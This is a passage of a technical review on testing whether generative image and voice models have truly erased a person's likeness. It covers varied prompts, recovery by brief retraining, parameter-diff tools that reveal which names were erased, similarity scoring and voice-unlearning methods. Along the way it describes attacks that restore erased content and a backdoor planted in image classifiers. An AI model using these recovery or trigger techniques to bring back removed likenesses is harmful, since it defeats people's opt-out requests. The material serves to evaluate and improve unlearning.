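A prompt is useful only if the original, unedited model draws the person when given it. Otherwise, the edit did not cause the edited model's failure. Almost any model can also learn to imitate almost anyone with enough examples, so once a retrained reference imitates the person as well as the edited model does, testers learn nothing more about the removal by trying harder. Testers should therefore run each condition on the original, edited and retrained models, and fix the prompts, the number of outputs and the amount of training before they see any results.

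### Asking by name and by description

Many erasure methods train the edit on the name alone or on a short phrase such as "a photo of Barack Obama". Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) show in *Unlearn in Context* why such an edit can miss other prompts that name the same person. An image model first turns the prompt into an embedding, and the embedding of a name shifts with the words around it. To test how far it can shift before the picture changes, they added random noise to the embedding of a prompt for a church in unedited Stable Diffusion. At a noise ratio of 0.3, a classifier still had "church" among its top five guesses for 91% of the pictures. That share fell to 54% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.8. A range of nearby embeddings therefore produces the same subject, and an edit that changes the model's response to one of them may leave its response to the others unchanged.

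Their remedy, Diversified Unlearning, trains the edit on prompts that put the name in many contexts. For "Henry Cavill waving", the edited model is trained to match the original model's prediction for a neutral subject waving, so that only the actor changes. They added this to five existing methods, erased ten celebrities at once, and generated 2,000 images from prompts at eight levels of complexity. A model that takes both images and text then rated the resemblance to the celebrities from 0 to 100. Adding Diversified Unlearning lowered the ratings for all five methods, for example from 11.8 to 5.5 for ESD (the method of Gandikota and colleagues) and from 29.5 to 13.5 for ACE, which had erased least.

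The difference was larger under a probe that adds random noise. Under noise, a method called AP scored 39.6 when trained without varied prompts and 14.9 when trained with them. The model trained without them had scored only 13.6 on ordinary prompts, so a tester who used only those would have measured about a third of the resemblance it could still produce. But varied training gave worse results in 7 of 50 comparisons, and with one method it raised the resemblance to the video-game character Mario from 21.8 to 26.6.

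A low rating can also come from general damage to the model, since a model that draws everyone badly will also fail to draw the erased person. For AGE, another of the five methods, the rating for 15 subjects that the edit should not have affected was 7 out of 100, compared with 77 for ACE. Every test therefore needs prompts for other people as a control.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) scores forgetting in language models by the worst result across direct, indirect and reversed forms of a question. For an illustrator, a comparable set of prompts would include her pen names, the titles of her books, and plain descriptions of her ink and pale washes.

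### Supplying a sample

Some products accept a picture or recording along with the prompt, and voice systems can copy a speaker from a short clip. An imitation made this way may be based entirely on the sample, so it is not evidence that the person's data are still in the model.

A useful control is a sample from someone whose work the model cannot have seen, such as a student's unpublished drawings. If the model copies the student as closely as it copies the illustrator, it has a general ability to follow examples, which erasing the illustrator's name did not affect. If it copies the illustrator more closely, her data or her copyists' data may still be influencing it. Giving the retrained reference the same drawing can help distinguish these explanations.

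In a related probe, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025, *Memory Self-Regeneration*) ran the generation process backwards from a picture of the erased subject to noise, and then forwards again. A model edited with ESD rebuilt the erased content, while one edited with a method called MACE drifted away from it. The researchers take the rebuilt picture as a sign that ESD only hides the subject. That interpretation needs a control too, because a model may be able to rebuild a picture of something that wasn't in its training data.

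### Recovery after further training

The main experiment by Polowczyk and colleagues is a recovery test. They took erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained a small add-on for each with six pictures of the erased subject. They express the result as a recovery score,

$$\frac{\text{after recovery} - \text{after erasure}}{\text{original} - \text{after erasure}},$$

where each term is the share of pictures in which a classifier finds the subject. The score is 0 if nothing comes back and 1 if the ability returns in full. For parachutes erased with ESD, the share rose from 6% to 82%. The original model scored 100%, because the test used only prompts that it had answered correctly, so the recovery score is 76/94, or 0.81. With AdvUnlearn, a method that trains the edit against hostile prompts, the share rose only from 2% to 6%, a score of 0.04. Polowczyk and colleagues call erasure that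 reverses quickly short-term forgetting, and erasure that resists recovery long-term forgetting.

They also conclude that a few samples readily bring back Van Gogh's style, but the increases they report are modest. The share of pictures that a classifier recognised rose from 16% to 28% for ESD, from 32% to 52% for another method, and by four percentage points for a third. It did not change for the remaining three. If each figure comes from 50 pictures, as in the object tests, ESD rose from 8 pictures to 14, which could be due to chance. For celebrities, they show example pictures of two actors but give no rates.

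Further training can restore a model's ability to depict an erased person, even when nobody intends it to. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, trained edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten related subjects in turn, with 50 images for each. They generated these images with another model and used a classifier to discard any that contained the erased subject. The table gives the percentage of the edited models' output images in which a classifier recognised the erased subject before and after this training. The methods UCE and MACE edit the layers through which the prompt enters the network.

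| Target | Original model | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Pitt | 68 | 3 → 54 | 4 → 33 | 4 → 24 |
| Angelina Jolie | 92 | 8 → 52 | 28 → 32 | 34 → 36 |
| Lionel Messi | 71 | 8 → 55 | 28 → 38 | 24 → 36 |
| Van Gogh's style | 98 | 8 → 44 | – | 31 → 53 |

For all three celebrities, ESD had the lowest rate of the three methods right after the edit and the highest after further training. A tester who used only prompts would have ranked ESD first, but it comes last in a recovery test.

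The same thing can happen in a developer's ordinary work. Developers often update an existing model instead of training a new one, and mix steps that erase subjects with steps that teach new ones. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) reports that harmless further training can bring erased concepts back. A recovery test therefore also helps predict whether a claim about the model's abilities will still hold after the next update.

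### Retained knowledge or an easy subject

Researchers disagree about what quick recovery proves. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses relearning speed as a measure of unlearning, with slower relearning indicating better unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects that the recovered information may have remained in the model after unlearning or may have been added by the test. This objection is serious for likenesses. The ten subjects in the Van Gogh test included Impressionism, Expressionism and Fauvism, and pictures in those styles teach a model part of what it needs to produce a Van Gogh, even if it was never trained on one.

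One safeguard is to keep the answer out of the training material. For language models, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) required that the relearning text give no direct information about the test questions. This only reduces the problem, because text that meets the requirement can still be more or less closely related to the removed subject. In *BLUR* (2025), text closely related to the removed subject restored more of the old answers than text about retained subjects did. Even the filler text Lorem Ipsum improved the answers slightly. It contains nothing about the subject, so the improvement came either from knowledge still in the model or from a general repair of its fluency.

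Another approach is to look for recovered content that the samples did not contain. Polowczyk and colleagues took a model from which nudity had been erased and retrained it on pictures of men only. The model again produced nude women as well as nude men, which the samples alone can hardly explain.

The most direct solution is to run the same recovery test on a retrained reference. The reference will learn the likeness as fast as the edited model if the person is simply easy to learn, and more slowly if the edited model has kept something. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from image classifiers with a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker plants in the training images to make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer whenever the pattern appears. An edit to the last layer cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. One training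 step on 120 clean images and 8 with the pattern brought the attack back, while a clean model stayed near zero. Similar material could not have helped, because ordinary images contain nothing like the pattern.

Faces do resemble one another, and there the result is less clear-cut. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, removed male faces from a small generator of celebrity faces and the digit 1 from a generator of handwritten digits. They then trained each edited model on 20 examples of the removed class, and did the same with a reference that had trained only on the retained data. Their measure is the edited model's change divided by the reference's,

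$$\frac{|p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}|}{|p^{\text{ref}}_{\text{after}} - p^{\text{ref}}_{\text{before}}|},$$

where $p$ is the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the removed class. For male faces, the ratio was between 1.33 and 1.53 for the four unlearning methods. The edited models had apparently kept something. But the ratio also means that the reference, which had never seen a male face, recovered between two thirds and three quarters as much as they did. Without the reference, a tester might have attributed the whole recovery to retained knowledge.

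For the digit, the ratio was between 0 and 0.32, and Mandal and Gottwald take this slow relearning as a sign that the unlearning succeeded. But a model equivalent to the reference would relearn as fast as the reference does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a model over-unlearned if it has lost more than retraining would remove, which they note can also be detected. Each of Mandal and Gottwald's ratios comes from a single run with 128 generated images per measurement, so the smaller differences between methods may be chance.

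In the illustrator's case, suppose a tester trains the edited model and a reference model, which was built without her work, on the same ten drawings. The edited model's imitations rise from 5 in 100 to 50 in 100 (the numbers are invented). If the reference model's rise from 10 to 48, her style is easy to learn, and the test is little evidence of retained data. If they rise only to 20, the edited model has probably retained something from her work. The reference model may produce some imitations even before this training. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a language model that had never trained on the target facts still gave a considerable share of the right answers, apparently because the retained examples were similar.

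A model that recovers slowly in one test may recover quickly in another. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), existing recovery tests did little to restore a removed class in image classifiers, but a new test that exploited how classes cluster inside the model restored it with a handful of images.

### Traces in the parameters

Even unlimited prompting cannot rule out that a model still contains what it learned about the person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any model, one can build a second with exactly the same outputs whose hidden layer also contains everything the original model had learned, connected to the output by weights of zero. No test of outputs can distinguish the two. Something similar seems to happen in practice. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that many unlearning methods appear to succeed mainly because the last layer no longer matches the features beneath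 it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure the hidden layers directly, using small classifiers called probes. They compare the edited model, layer by layer, with several models retrained without the removed class. A probe can still find that class in a retrained model's layers because the class resembles others the model knows, so a probe score of zero is the wrong target for the edited model.

The edit itself also leaves a trace. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, present TRACER, a program that works out what a developer erased by comparing the original parameters with the edited ones, without generating a picture. It subtracts one set from the other and then takes a list of candidate words, 1,000 in the standard test. For each word, it finds the direction in which that word enters the changed layers. The share of the change that a set $S$ of words accounts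 for is

$$\phi(S) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\operatorname{tr}(G)},$$

where $G$ summarises the changes, $P_S$ keeps only the part of them that lies along the words in $S$, and the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up their strength. TRACER picks the word that raises this share most, repeats the step with what is left, and estimates the number of erased concepts from a sharp drop in how clearly the next word stands out.

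For image models, it identified the exact set of erased objects in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the erasure method and the number of objects. For artistic styles, it was right every time except with ten styles erased by ESD, where it reached 92%. Comparing pictures from the two models worked far less well, finding only 16% of the objects when ESD had erased five, even when the number of erased objects was given. Deng and colleagues left faces out of the evaluation because the erasure methods they tried also damaged pictures of other subjects.

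TRACER identifies whom a developer tried to erase, but it doesn't test whether the model can still imitate them. It needs the original parameters, so it mainly applies to edits of openly released models. It is a risk for an artist who wanted a quiet removal, because others can use it to learn which name to try. Exact deletion does not prevent such leaks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built simple models in which deletion gives the same parameters as retraining. An attacker who had the versions from before and after deletion could still identify the deleted records, with a score of 0.89 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

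### How many outputs, and from how many models

Suppose a tester generates 300 outputs and finds no imitation. If the model's true rate is $p$ per output, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the solution of

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

So the true rate could be as high as about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs, when none of them imitates the person. After 100 clean outputs, the true rate could still be about 3%, and a tester needs about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, a user who generates 100 pictures has a 63% chance of getting at least one imitation, and a service that generates a million pictures from such prompts will produce about 10,000 imitations.

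Mandal and Gottwald define suppression in these terms, as a guarantee that

$$P\big(\mathrm{sim}(x, D_f) \ge \delta\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

The probability that an output $x$ reaches similarity $\delta$ to the removed data $D_f$ must be at most $\varepsilon$. If 300 outputs all stay below $\delta$, they support an $\varepsilon$ of about 1% at that threshold.

The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent and that the scoring misses nothing. If success depends mostly on the prompt's wording, 300 outputs from three prompts are closer to three trials than to 300. If the scoring recognises only 80% of imitations, the limit rises to about 1.2%. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test.

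An average score describes what a typical user will see. Someone who wants an imitation will generate many outputs and keep the best, so the highest score in a batch of 100 better describes what that person will get. The highest score tends to rise with batch size, even for a model that never had the person's data, so the edited model and the reference need batches of the same size. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly argues that nearly all privacy tests average over random samples and can therefore miss leaks about particular samples. A report should give the average score, the highest score and the batch size.

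Chance also enters before any output exists, in the training of the original model and often in the edit. A random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, controls each step. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, tested how much the training seed matters for small image classifiers. They compared eleven unlearning runs from one trained model with one run from each of eleven trained models. For a test result $Z$ and a training seed $S$, the total variance is

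$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid S]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid S)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the variation between trained models. A tester who starts from a single model cannot detect it, however often they repeat the edit. Two of the methods involve no randomness, so they look perfectly stable because they give identical results whenever they start from the same model. But their results varied especially widely across the eleven models. The size of this effect in image generators is still unknown.

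The training seed of an edited model does not matter when judging that one release, because users get only that model. Seeds do matter when claiming that an erasure method works in general, and when training the reference models. Suppose five references with different seeds produce between 15 and 30 imitations per 100 after the same recovery training. An edited model that produces 28 is within the range that seed differences could explain, while one that produces 50 has probably kept some of what it learned about the person.

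## Scoring resemblance in a face or voice

To count imitations, a tester needs a rule for deciding which outputs pass as the person. For faces and voices, most testers take this rule from biometric verification, which compares two samples to decide whether they come from the same person. Phones use it to recognise their owner's face, and banks use it to check a caller's voice.

### From two samples to a decision

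To test whether a generated clip passes as a certain singer, a tester runs the clip and a genuine recording of her through a speaker-recognition network and computes the cosine similarity $s$ of the two embeddings. The clip counts as a match if $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. A single genuine sample may be unrepresentative, so many testers average the embeddings of several, as *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (2026) does for generated faces.

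Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false match occurs when samples of two different people score $\tau$ or more, and a miss occurs when two samples of the same person score less. Testers measure both rates on real people:

$$\text{false match rate} = \frac{\text{different-person pairs with } s \ge \tau}{\text{all different-person pairs}}, \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{same-person pairs with } s < \tau}{\text{all same-person pairs}}.$$

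Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases misses. Researchers usually compare networks by the equal error rate, which is the value of both error rates at the threshold where they are equal.

Even at a false match rate of 0.1%, if the tester compares the singer with 100,000 other people, about 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 of them will match her. Similarly, a model that had never trained on the singer and produced a new random voice every time would match her about once in 1,000 outputs, so about ten matches in 10,000 outputs would be expected by chance.

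*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared real recordings in 100 pairs by the same speaker and 100 pairs by different speakers. The same-speaker pairs scored 0.66 on average, with the middle half between 0.57 and 0.76. The different-speaker pairs averaged 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17. A threshold of 0.4 would separate most of these pairs, but 100 different-speaker pairs are far too few to establish a false match rate of 0.1%. Even if none of them matched falsely, the true rate could still be about 3%.

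A similarity threshold that wasn't set for the task at hand can fail badly. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) put a filter in front of a speech generator that copies the voice in a clip. The filter compared each incoming clip with recordings of one protected speaker and swapped in a different voice if any comparison scored above 0.86, the default threshold of the network that did the scoring. The output's similarity to the incoming clip fell from 0.88 to 0.63 for the protected speaker, as intended, but also from 0.87 to 0.63 for everyone else, apparently because the filter matched most other people to the protected speaker. When the researchers gave the filter the correct identities, similarity for the others stayed at 0.87.

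A substitute voice scores about 0.63 on this network, while different speakers average 0.09 on the network that Kim and colleagues used. Both networks build on the speech model WavLM.

### Celebrity classifiers

Papers on concept erasure often use a simpler tool, a celebrity classifier, which is a network that assigns each face to one name on a fixed list. The usual choice is the GIPHY Celebrity Detector. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) defines target accuracy as the share of pictures for which the classifier's first guess is the erased person's name. This share should be close to zero after a successful edit.

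In a common version of the test, which *UnHype* (2026) takes over from the paper on MACE, a single edited model has to erase 100 celebrities and keep 100 others. The prompts follow five templates, such as "a photo of" plus the name. *SELECT* (2025) combines the two halves of the test in one score, the harmonic mean

$$H_c = \frac{2}{(1-\mathrm{Acc}_e)^{-1} + (\mathrm{Acc}_s)^{-1}},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_e$ is the classifier's accuracy on the erased celebrities and $\mathrm{Acc}_s$ its accuracy on the retained ones. If it still recognises 10% of the pictures of the erased group and 80% of those of the retained group, the score is 2/(1/0.9 + 1/0.8), or about 0.85. A model that can no longer draw anyone scores close to 0, because the second term in the denominator becomes very large.

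*SELECT* uses this score to test what an edited model should draw in place of the erased person. It compares the simplest substitute, "a person" for everybody, with a separate substitute for each celebrity. With the editing method SPEED, separate substitutes raised the score from 82.0 to 88.0 out of 100. With MACE, they lowered it from 87.3 to 86.3 because the stronger erasure reduced accuracy on the retained celebrities.

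These results come from tests on very famous people. The list of 100 in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) includes Barack Obama, Elvis Presley and Angelina Jolie. The *Neighbor-Aware* test keeps a prompt naming two people only if the classifier recognises both with at least 99% confidence before the edit. *Z-Erase* (2026) reports that its image generator could not draw every celebrity faithfully, so the researchers checked the pictures by eye and chose the names accordingly. Such selection is reasonable, but it leaves out people whom the model draws only moderately well, such as those with just enough training pictures to reach the imitation threshold of Verma and colleagues. Erasure methods may perform differently on these people.

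### Damage to other faces

An edit that removes one face usually changes others, because the model uses much of the same structure to draw all of them. The table gives Pham and colleagues' resemblance ratings, from 0 to 100, for the ten celebrities they erased and the 15 subjects that the edit should have left alone. It includes results with and without training on varied prompts.

| Method | Erased ten, original | 15 others, original | Erased ten, varied prompts | 15 others, varied prompts |
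|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.5 | 31.4 | 2.8 | 24.4 |
| ESD | 11.8 | 31.7 | 5.5 | 46.2 |
| AP | 13.6 | 15.0 | 6.1 | 51.2 |
| AGE | 18.8 | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| ACE | 29.5 | 76.7 | 13.5 | 75.1 |

With AGE in its original form, the celebrities who should have been erased were more recognisable than the subjects who should have been kept. UCE left the ten celebrities least recognisable but also damaged the other subjects heavily. ACE left the celebrities more recognisable than UCE did but damaged the other subjects less. Varied prompts helped AP most, making the erased celebrities less recognisable and the other subjects much more recognisable.

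The choice of score also affects the ranking. AGE erased the ten people almost as well as UCE when measured by CLIP similarity between images (60.7 versus 60.6), but it left four times as much resemblance as UCE according to the ratings in the table.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measures how much erasing one person changes a model's pictures of each of several other people. It uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of pictures differ, so a lower value means less change. When the existing method AdaVD erased Bruce Lee, the distance was 13.1 for Tom Cruise, 6.7 for Marilyn Monroe, 6.4 for Anne Hathaway and 5.1 for Melania Trump. The paper's own method, CARE, tries to separate what is specific to the erased person from what all faces share, and it reduced these distances to 5.9, 3.3, 5.1 and 4.4. Tom Cruise's pictures also changed most when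 AdaVD erased Marilyn Monroe (9.3), so a tester can't rely on resemblance to the erased person to predict who will be affected.

FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it cannot show whether a retained actor still looks like himself. For the erased person, the paper uses a CLIP score between picture and text. For Bruce Lee, this score was 20.7 with AdaVD and 18.4 with CARE. Interpreting the difference requires scoring pictures of other men against the same text. If they also score about 18, little of the likeness is left with CARE.

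### People on no list

A classifier with a fixed list of celebrities can't show whether a model still imitates a private person. Suppose a woman who is not on the list asks a developer to remove her, and the edited model still draws her perfectly. The classifier labels the portrait as the most similar celebrity, so its accuracy for her is zero both before and after the edit.

A tester can avoid this problem by comparing the outputs directly with the person's own photographs. *PIU* (2026) does this with Arc2Face, an image generator that draws a person from the embedding of a photograph instead of from a name. *PIU* erases one person at a time, then measures how similar 25 generated pictures are to the average embedding of that person's photographs and checks which person's average each picture is closest to. The second measure also needs a threshold, because even a face that resembles nobody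 in the collection is closest to someone.

*PIU* also illustrates the risk of scoring an edit with a network that was used to make it. Arc2Face generates faces from the embeddings of ArcFace, a face-recognition network, and the edit also trains on ArcFace embeddings. The researchers used ArcFace again to sort their unlabelled photographs by person and to score the results. Training against one network's embeddings may produce changes that affect that network's scores but that people hardly notice. A low ArcFace score would then exaggerate the loss of likeness.

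Scoring with several networks reduces the risk. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) scored its generated speech with four networks, two of which the speech generator had used. It compared the results with the distances between genuine recordings of the same speaker and the distances to a similar-sounding speaker, which gives each network's scores a scale.

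A face-recognition system has to find a face in a picture before it can compute an embedding, and this step can also distort the result. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* reports that a conventional detector setting of 0.5 missed many faces in generated images, so the scores mostly reflected which pictures the detector had skipped. The researchers therefore lowered the setting to 0.1. If a detector finds faces in only 40 of 100 pictures, the average similarity covers only those 40, and the other 60 may include good likenesses. A tester should therefore report how many pictures received a score.

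### Why deleting recordings does not stop voice cloning

Zero-shot text-to-speech systems take a text and a clip of someone speaking, often only three seconds long, and read the text aloud in that person's voice. "Zero-shot" means the system needs no training on the speaker. It has learned how voices vary by training on recordings of thousands of other people, and the clip supplies the details of this speaker's voice.

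To test what deletion achieves in such a system, Kim and colleagues trained VoiceBox on about 50,000 hours of speech from roughly 7,000 people, then retrained it from scratch without ten of them. They gave both models three-second clips of those ten speakers. The average similarity between clip and output was 0.708 for the original model and 0.687 for the retrained one. For people in neither training set, the original model reached 0.649, about as high as two genuine recordings of the same person usually score on that network.

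Complete deletion reduced the similarity by 0.02. The retrained model had never trained on the ten speakers, so the data claim was true of it, but anyone with three seconds of their speech could still use the model to clone their voices.

### Training a model to answer in another voice

Kim and colleagues therefore trained the model to respond to clips of the ten speakers with somebody else's voice. They propose two methods:

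- Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU) joins a clip of a removed speaker to a clip of a retained one, hides the second clip, and trains the model to fill the gap with the retained speaker's speech.
- Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU) first gives the original model only a text, which it reads in a random voice. It then trains the edited model to produce that same speech when it receives the text together with a removed speaker's clip.

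VoiceBox normally fills a gap using the speech on both sides of it, but the joined clips in SGU provide speech on only one side. TGU avoids this weakness.

The table compares the two with simpler methods. "Other speakers" were never in the training data. The word error rate is the share of words that a speech recogniser transcribes wrongly.

| Model | Similarity, removed speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Word error rate, removed speakers | spk-ZRF, removed speakers |
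|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 0.846 |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 0.846 |
| Further training on the rest | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% | 0.853 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 0.842 |
| Pushing outputs away from the original's (KL) | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 0.810 |
| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 0.866 |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 0.871 |

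KL's similarity score was almost as good as TGU's, but a speech recogniser got nearly half of its words wrong, so the model had mostly lost the ability to speak when given these clips. TGU produced clear speech with a similarity score typical of two different people, and it hardly affected other speakers. Even when their clips resembled a removed speaker's voice (a similarity above 0.40), its outputs scored 0.622, compared with 0.637 for the original model.

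TGU's result is far below the retrained reference's 0.687, so it suppresses an ability that the model would have kept if the speakers' recordings had only been deleted from its training data. TGU also trains on those recordings to do this, so the edited model cannot support a claim that it no longer depends on the speakers' data.

The last column contains a measure of randomness that Kim and colleagues introduced, speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting (spk-ZRF). They worried that a model might always disguise a voice in the same way, for example by raising its pitch, which a user could reverse. For each test text $i$, they embed two clips: the edited model's output for the removed speaker's clip ($u_i$), and the original model's output for the text alone, in a random voice ($v_i$). The softmax function turns each embedding into positive shares that add up to 1, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence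 (JSD) measures how different the two sets of shares are. The score is

$$\text{spk-ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{JSD}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(u_i),\, \mathrm{softmax}(v_i)\big).$$

A value near 1 is supposed to mean that the edited model's voices are as random as those the original model produces without a clip. The scale is hard to interpret because the original model copied the ten speakers closely and still scored 0.846, only 0.025 less than TGU.

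The formula also compares clips only in pairs and doesn't measure whether the edited model's outputs differ from one another. If voices were spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, two random voices would be 3.3 apart on average, but a random voice would average only 2.5 from a fixed voice at 5. A model that always answered in one middling voice could therefore score better than a model with truly random voices. To detect a fixed disguise, a tester should compare the edited model's outputs with each other.

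Kim and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate how similar the output was to the clip, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the removed speakers, the original model scored 4.44, SGU 1.45 and TGU 1.28, so people confirmed the large drop.

In a recovery test, the researchers trained the TGU model again on the ten speakers. With 15 minutes of audio per speaker, similarity for those speakers returned to 0.735, but similarity for other speakers fell to 0.303. With one minute per speaker, similarity for the ten stayed at 0.162. The researchers argue that the longer training merely built a new speech model for those ten people, which an attacker could do with any ordinary system. That is plausible, but they did not test it by running the same training on a model that had never been trained on the ten speakers.

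### Longer lists of removed speakers

Lertpetchpun and colleagues removed 1, 15 or 100 speakers from another system, StyleTTS2, using an adaptation of TGU and some variants. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random output for a retained speaker resembles its clip more than a random output for a removed speaker resembles its own. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means complete separation. The best method reached 0.95 for one removed speaker, though its speech was noticeably worse. The best AUC was 0.77 for 15 speakers and 0.64 for 100.

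They also compared each output with the voices of the *other* removed speakers and recorded the highest similarity. It averaged 0.91 or more in nearly every test with several speakers, above the 0.86 threshold, which they interpret as leaked identity. But the filter with perfect knowledge, which answered in a retained speaker's voice, scored the same as the unedited model, 0.91 with 15 speakers and 0.94 with 100. The high scores therefore seem to arise mainly because almost any voice resembles somebody on a long list. The measure needs a baseline from unrelated voices before it can count as evidence of a leak.

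### Steering the model while it speaks

Retraining for every new request is slow. TruS, which Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, present, leaves the parameters alone and changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while generating speech. It first averages the activations for clips of 30 other speakers. Call this average $p$ and the activations for the person who has opted out $x$. The direction that distinguishes the person from the average is

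$$d = \frac{x-p}{\lVert x-p\rVert},$$

and TruS replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x - \alpha\,(x\cdot d)\,d.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ would remove everything in $x$ that lies along $d$. Lee and colleagues use 1.2, which subtracts slightly more than that. They apply the change only in layers and at steps where the person's activations differ enough from the average.

TruS needs one clip of the person. When Lee and colleagues tested it on F5-TTS, similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten people outside it. Kim and colleagues had already tested TGU on one speaker outside the training data, and similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186, although Lee and colleagues write that SGU and TGU cannot handle such people. The practical advantage of TruS is that it needs no training for each new request.

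A similarity of 0.477 is still high. When Lee and colleagues applied SGU to F5-TTS, the model produced more or less random voices, which scored 0.106 against the removed speakers. TruS therefore lowered the similarity only about a third of the way from the original 0.657 to the score of an unrelated voice. The measure of randomness barely changed, from 0.925 to 0.929.

Results from one system may not hold on another. When the earlier methods were repeated on F5-TTS, TGU reduced similarity only to 0.510, compared with 0.169 on VoiceBox, and took 430 hours of training on two graphics processors. SGU made the model much worse at imitating other speakers, lowering their similarity from 0.678 to 0.290.

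TruS also has to recognise when a clip belongs to someone who has opted out. The published results are based on the assumption that it always does, and the figures for everyone else are those of the unmodified model. In practice, a false match would alter the voice of a customer who had not opted out, and if TruS missed a match, the model could still clone someone who had. Anyone who runs the model themselves can also run it without TruS.

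### Recording conditions, accent and sex

Similarity scores also respond to things unrelated to who is speaking. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) divided one person's recordings into two groups and tested whether speaker-recognition networks could tell them apart. Since the speaker is the same, the equal error rate should be 50%, the same as guessing. For a widely used network, ECAPA-TDNN, it was 50% with random groups but 34% when one group held the short recordings and the other the long ones. Adding moderate white noise to one group also lowered it to 34%, and noise as loud as the speech lowered it to 5%. On another network, a simple change in the balance of high and low tones lowered it to between 1% and 7%, as if the two groups came from different people.

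An edited model that only adds hiss could appear to have lost the ability to imitate a voice. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend generating the same sentences as in the genuine recordings, comparing noise levels, and matching the tonal balance. In their experiment, the last step restored the error rate to about 50% for nearly all the networks.

Speaking style may have a similar effect. On a collection of emotional speech, the unmodified F5-TTS scored only 0.217 against the people it was copying, and TruS lowered this to 0.131. A tester who used a threshold of 0.4 set on calm speech would conclude that the original model could not imitate these people. The clones may have been poor, or the scoring network may handle emotional speech badly. Scores for pairs of genuine emotional recordings would help show which.

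Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, review the evidence that voices have no fixed imprint comparable to a fingerprint. One person's voice varies, different people's voices overlap, and embeddings also contain information about the words, the microphone and the length of the clip. Networks have reached equal error rates of 0.87% and 0.39% on a standard benchmark, but Yang and colleagues caution that these rates hold only for similar recordings. They also cite Lawrence Kersta, who in 1962 reported 99.65% correct identifications from comparing speech spectrograms by eye, a method forensic specialists have since rejected.

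The overall false match rate can understate how often a voice is confused with others of the same sex and accent. Carbonneau and colleagues found that speaker embeddings capture average pitch and timbre well but rhythm poorly. Because most men and women differ in pitch, their voices are easy to tell apart, and including these comparisons lowers the overall rate. As an invented example, suppose that 95 of the singer's 100 false matches come from the 5,000 women in the pool who share her accent. The false match rate among those women is 1.9%, 19 times the overall rate. If an edited model can no longer imitate the singer but still produces a woman's voice with the same accent, the relevant rate is 1.9%. Forensic examiners build this choice of comparison group into the likelihood ratio.

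Such effects also influence listeners. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), people gave higher speaker-similarity ratings to speakers with their own accent, even when all the recordings were genuine. The listeners in the study by Kim and colleagues rated clones of the removed speakers as more similar to the clip (4.44) than other genuine recordings of the same people (3.89). They were told to consider the voice along with acoustic conditions and background noise, which a clone may copy from the clip.

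### Where people and machines disagree

An imitation matters largely because people take it for the real person, so a tester wants to know whether the scores agree with human judgment. *Z-Erase* criticises earlier erasure work for relying on classifiers alone and adds human ratings. For voices, researchers have often assumed that the network that verifies speakers most accurately also best reflects what listeners hear.

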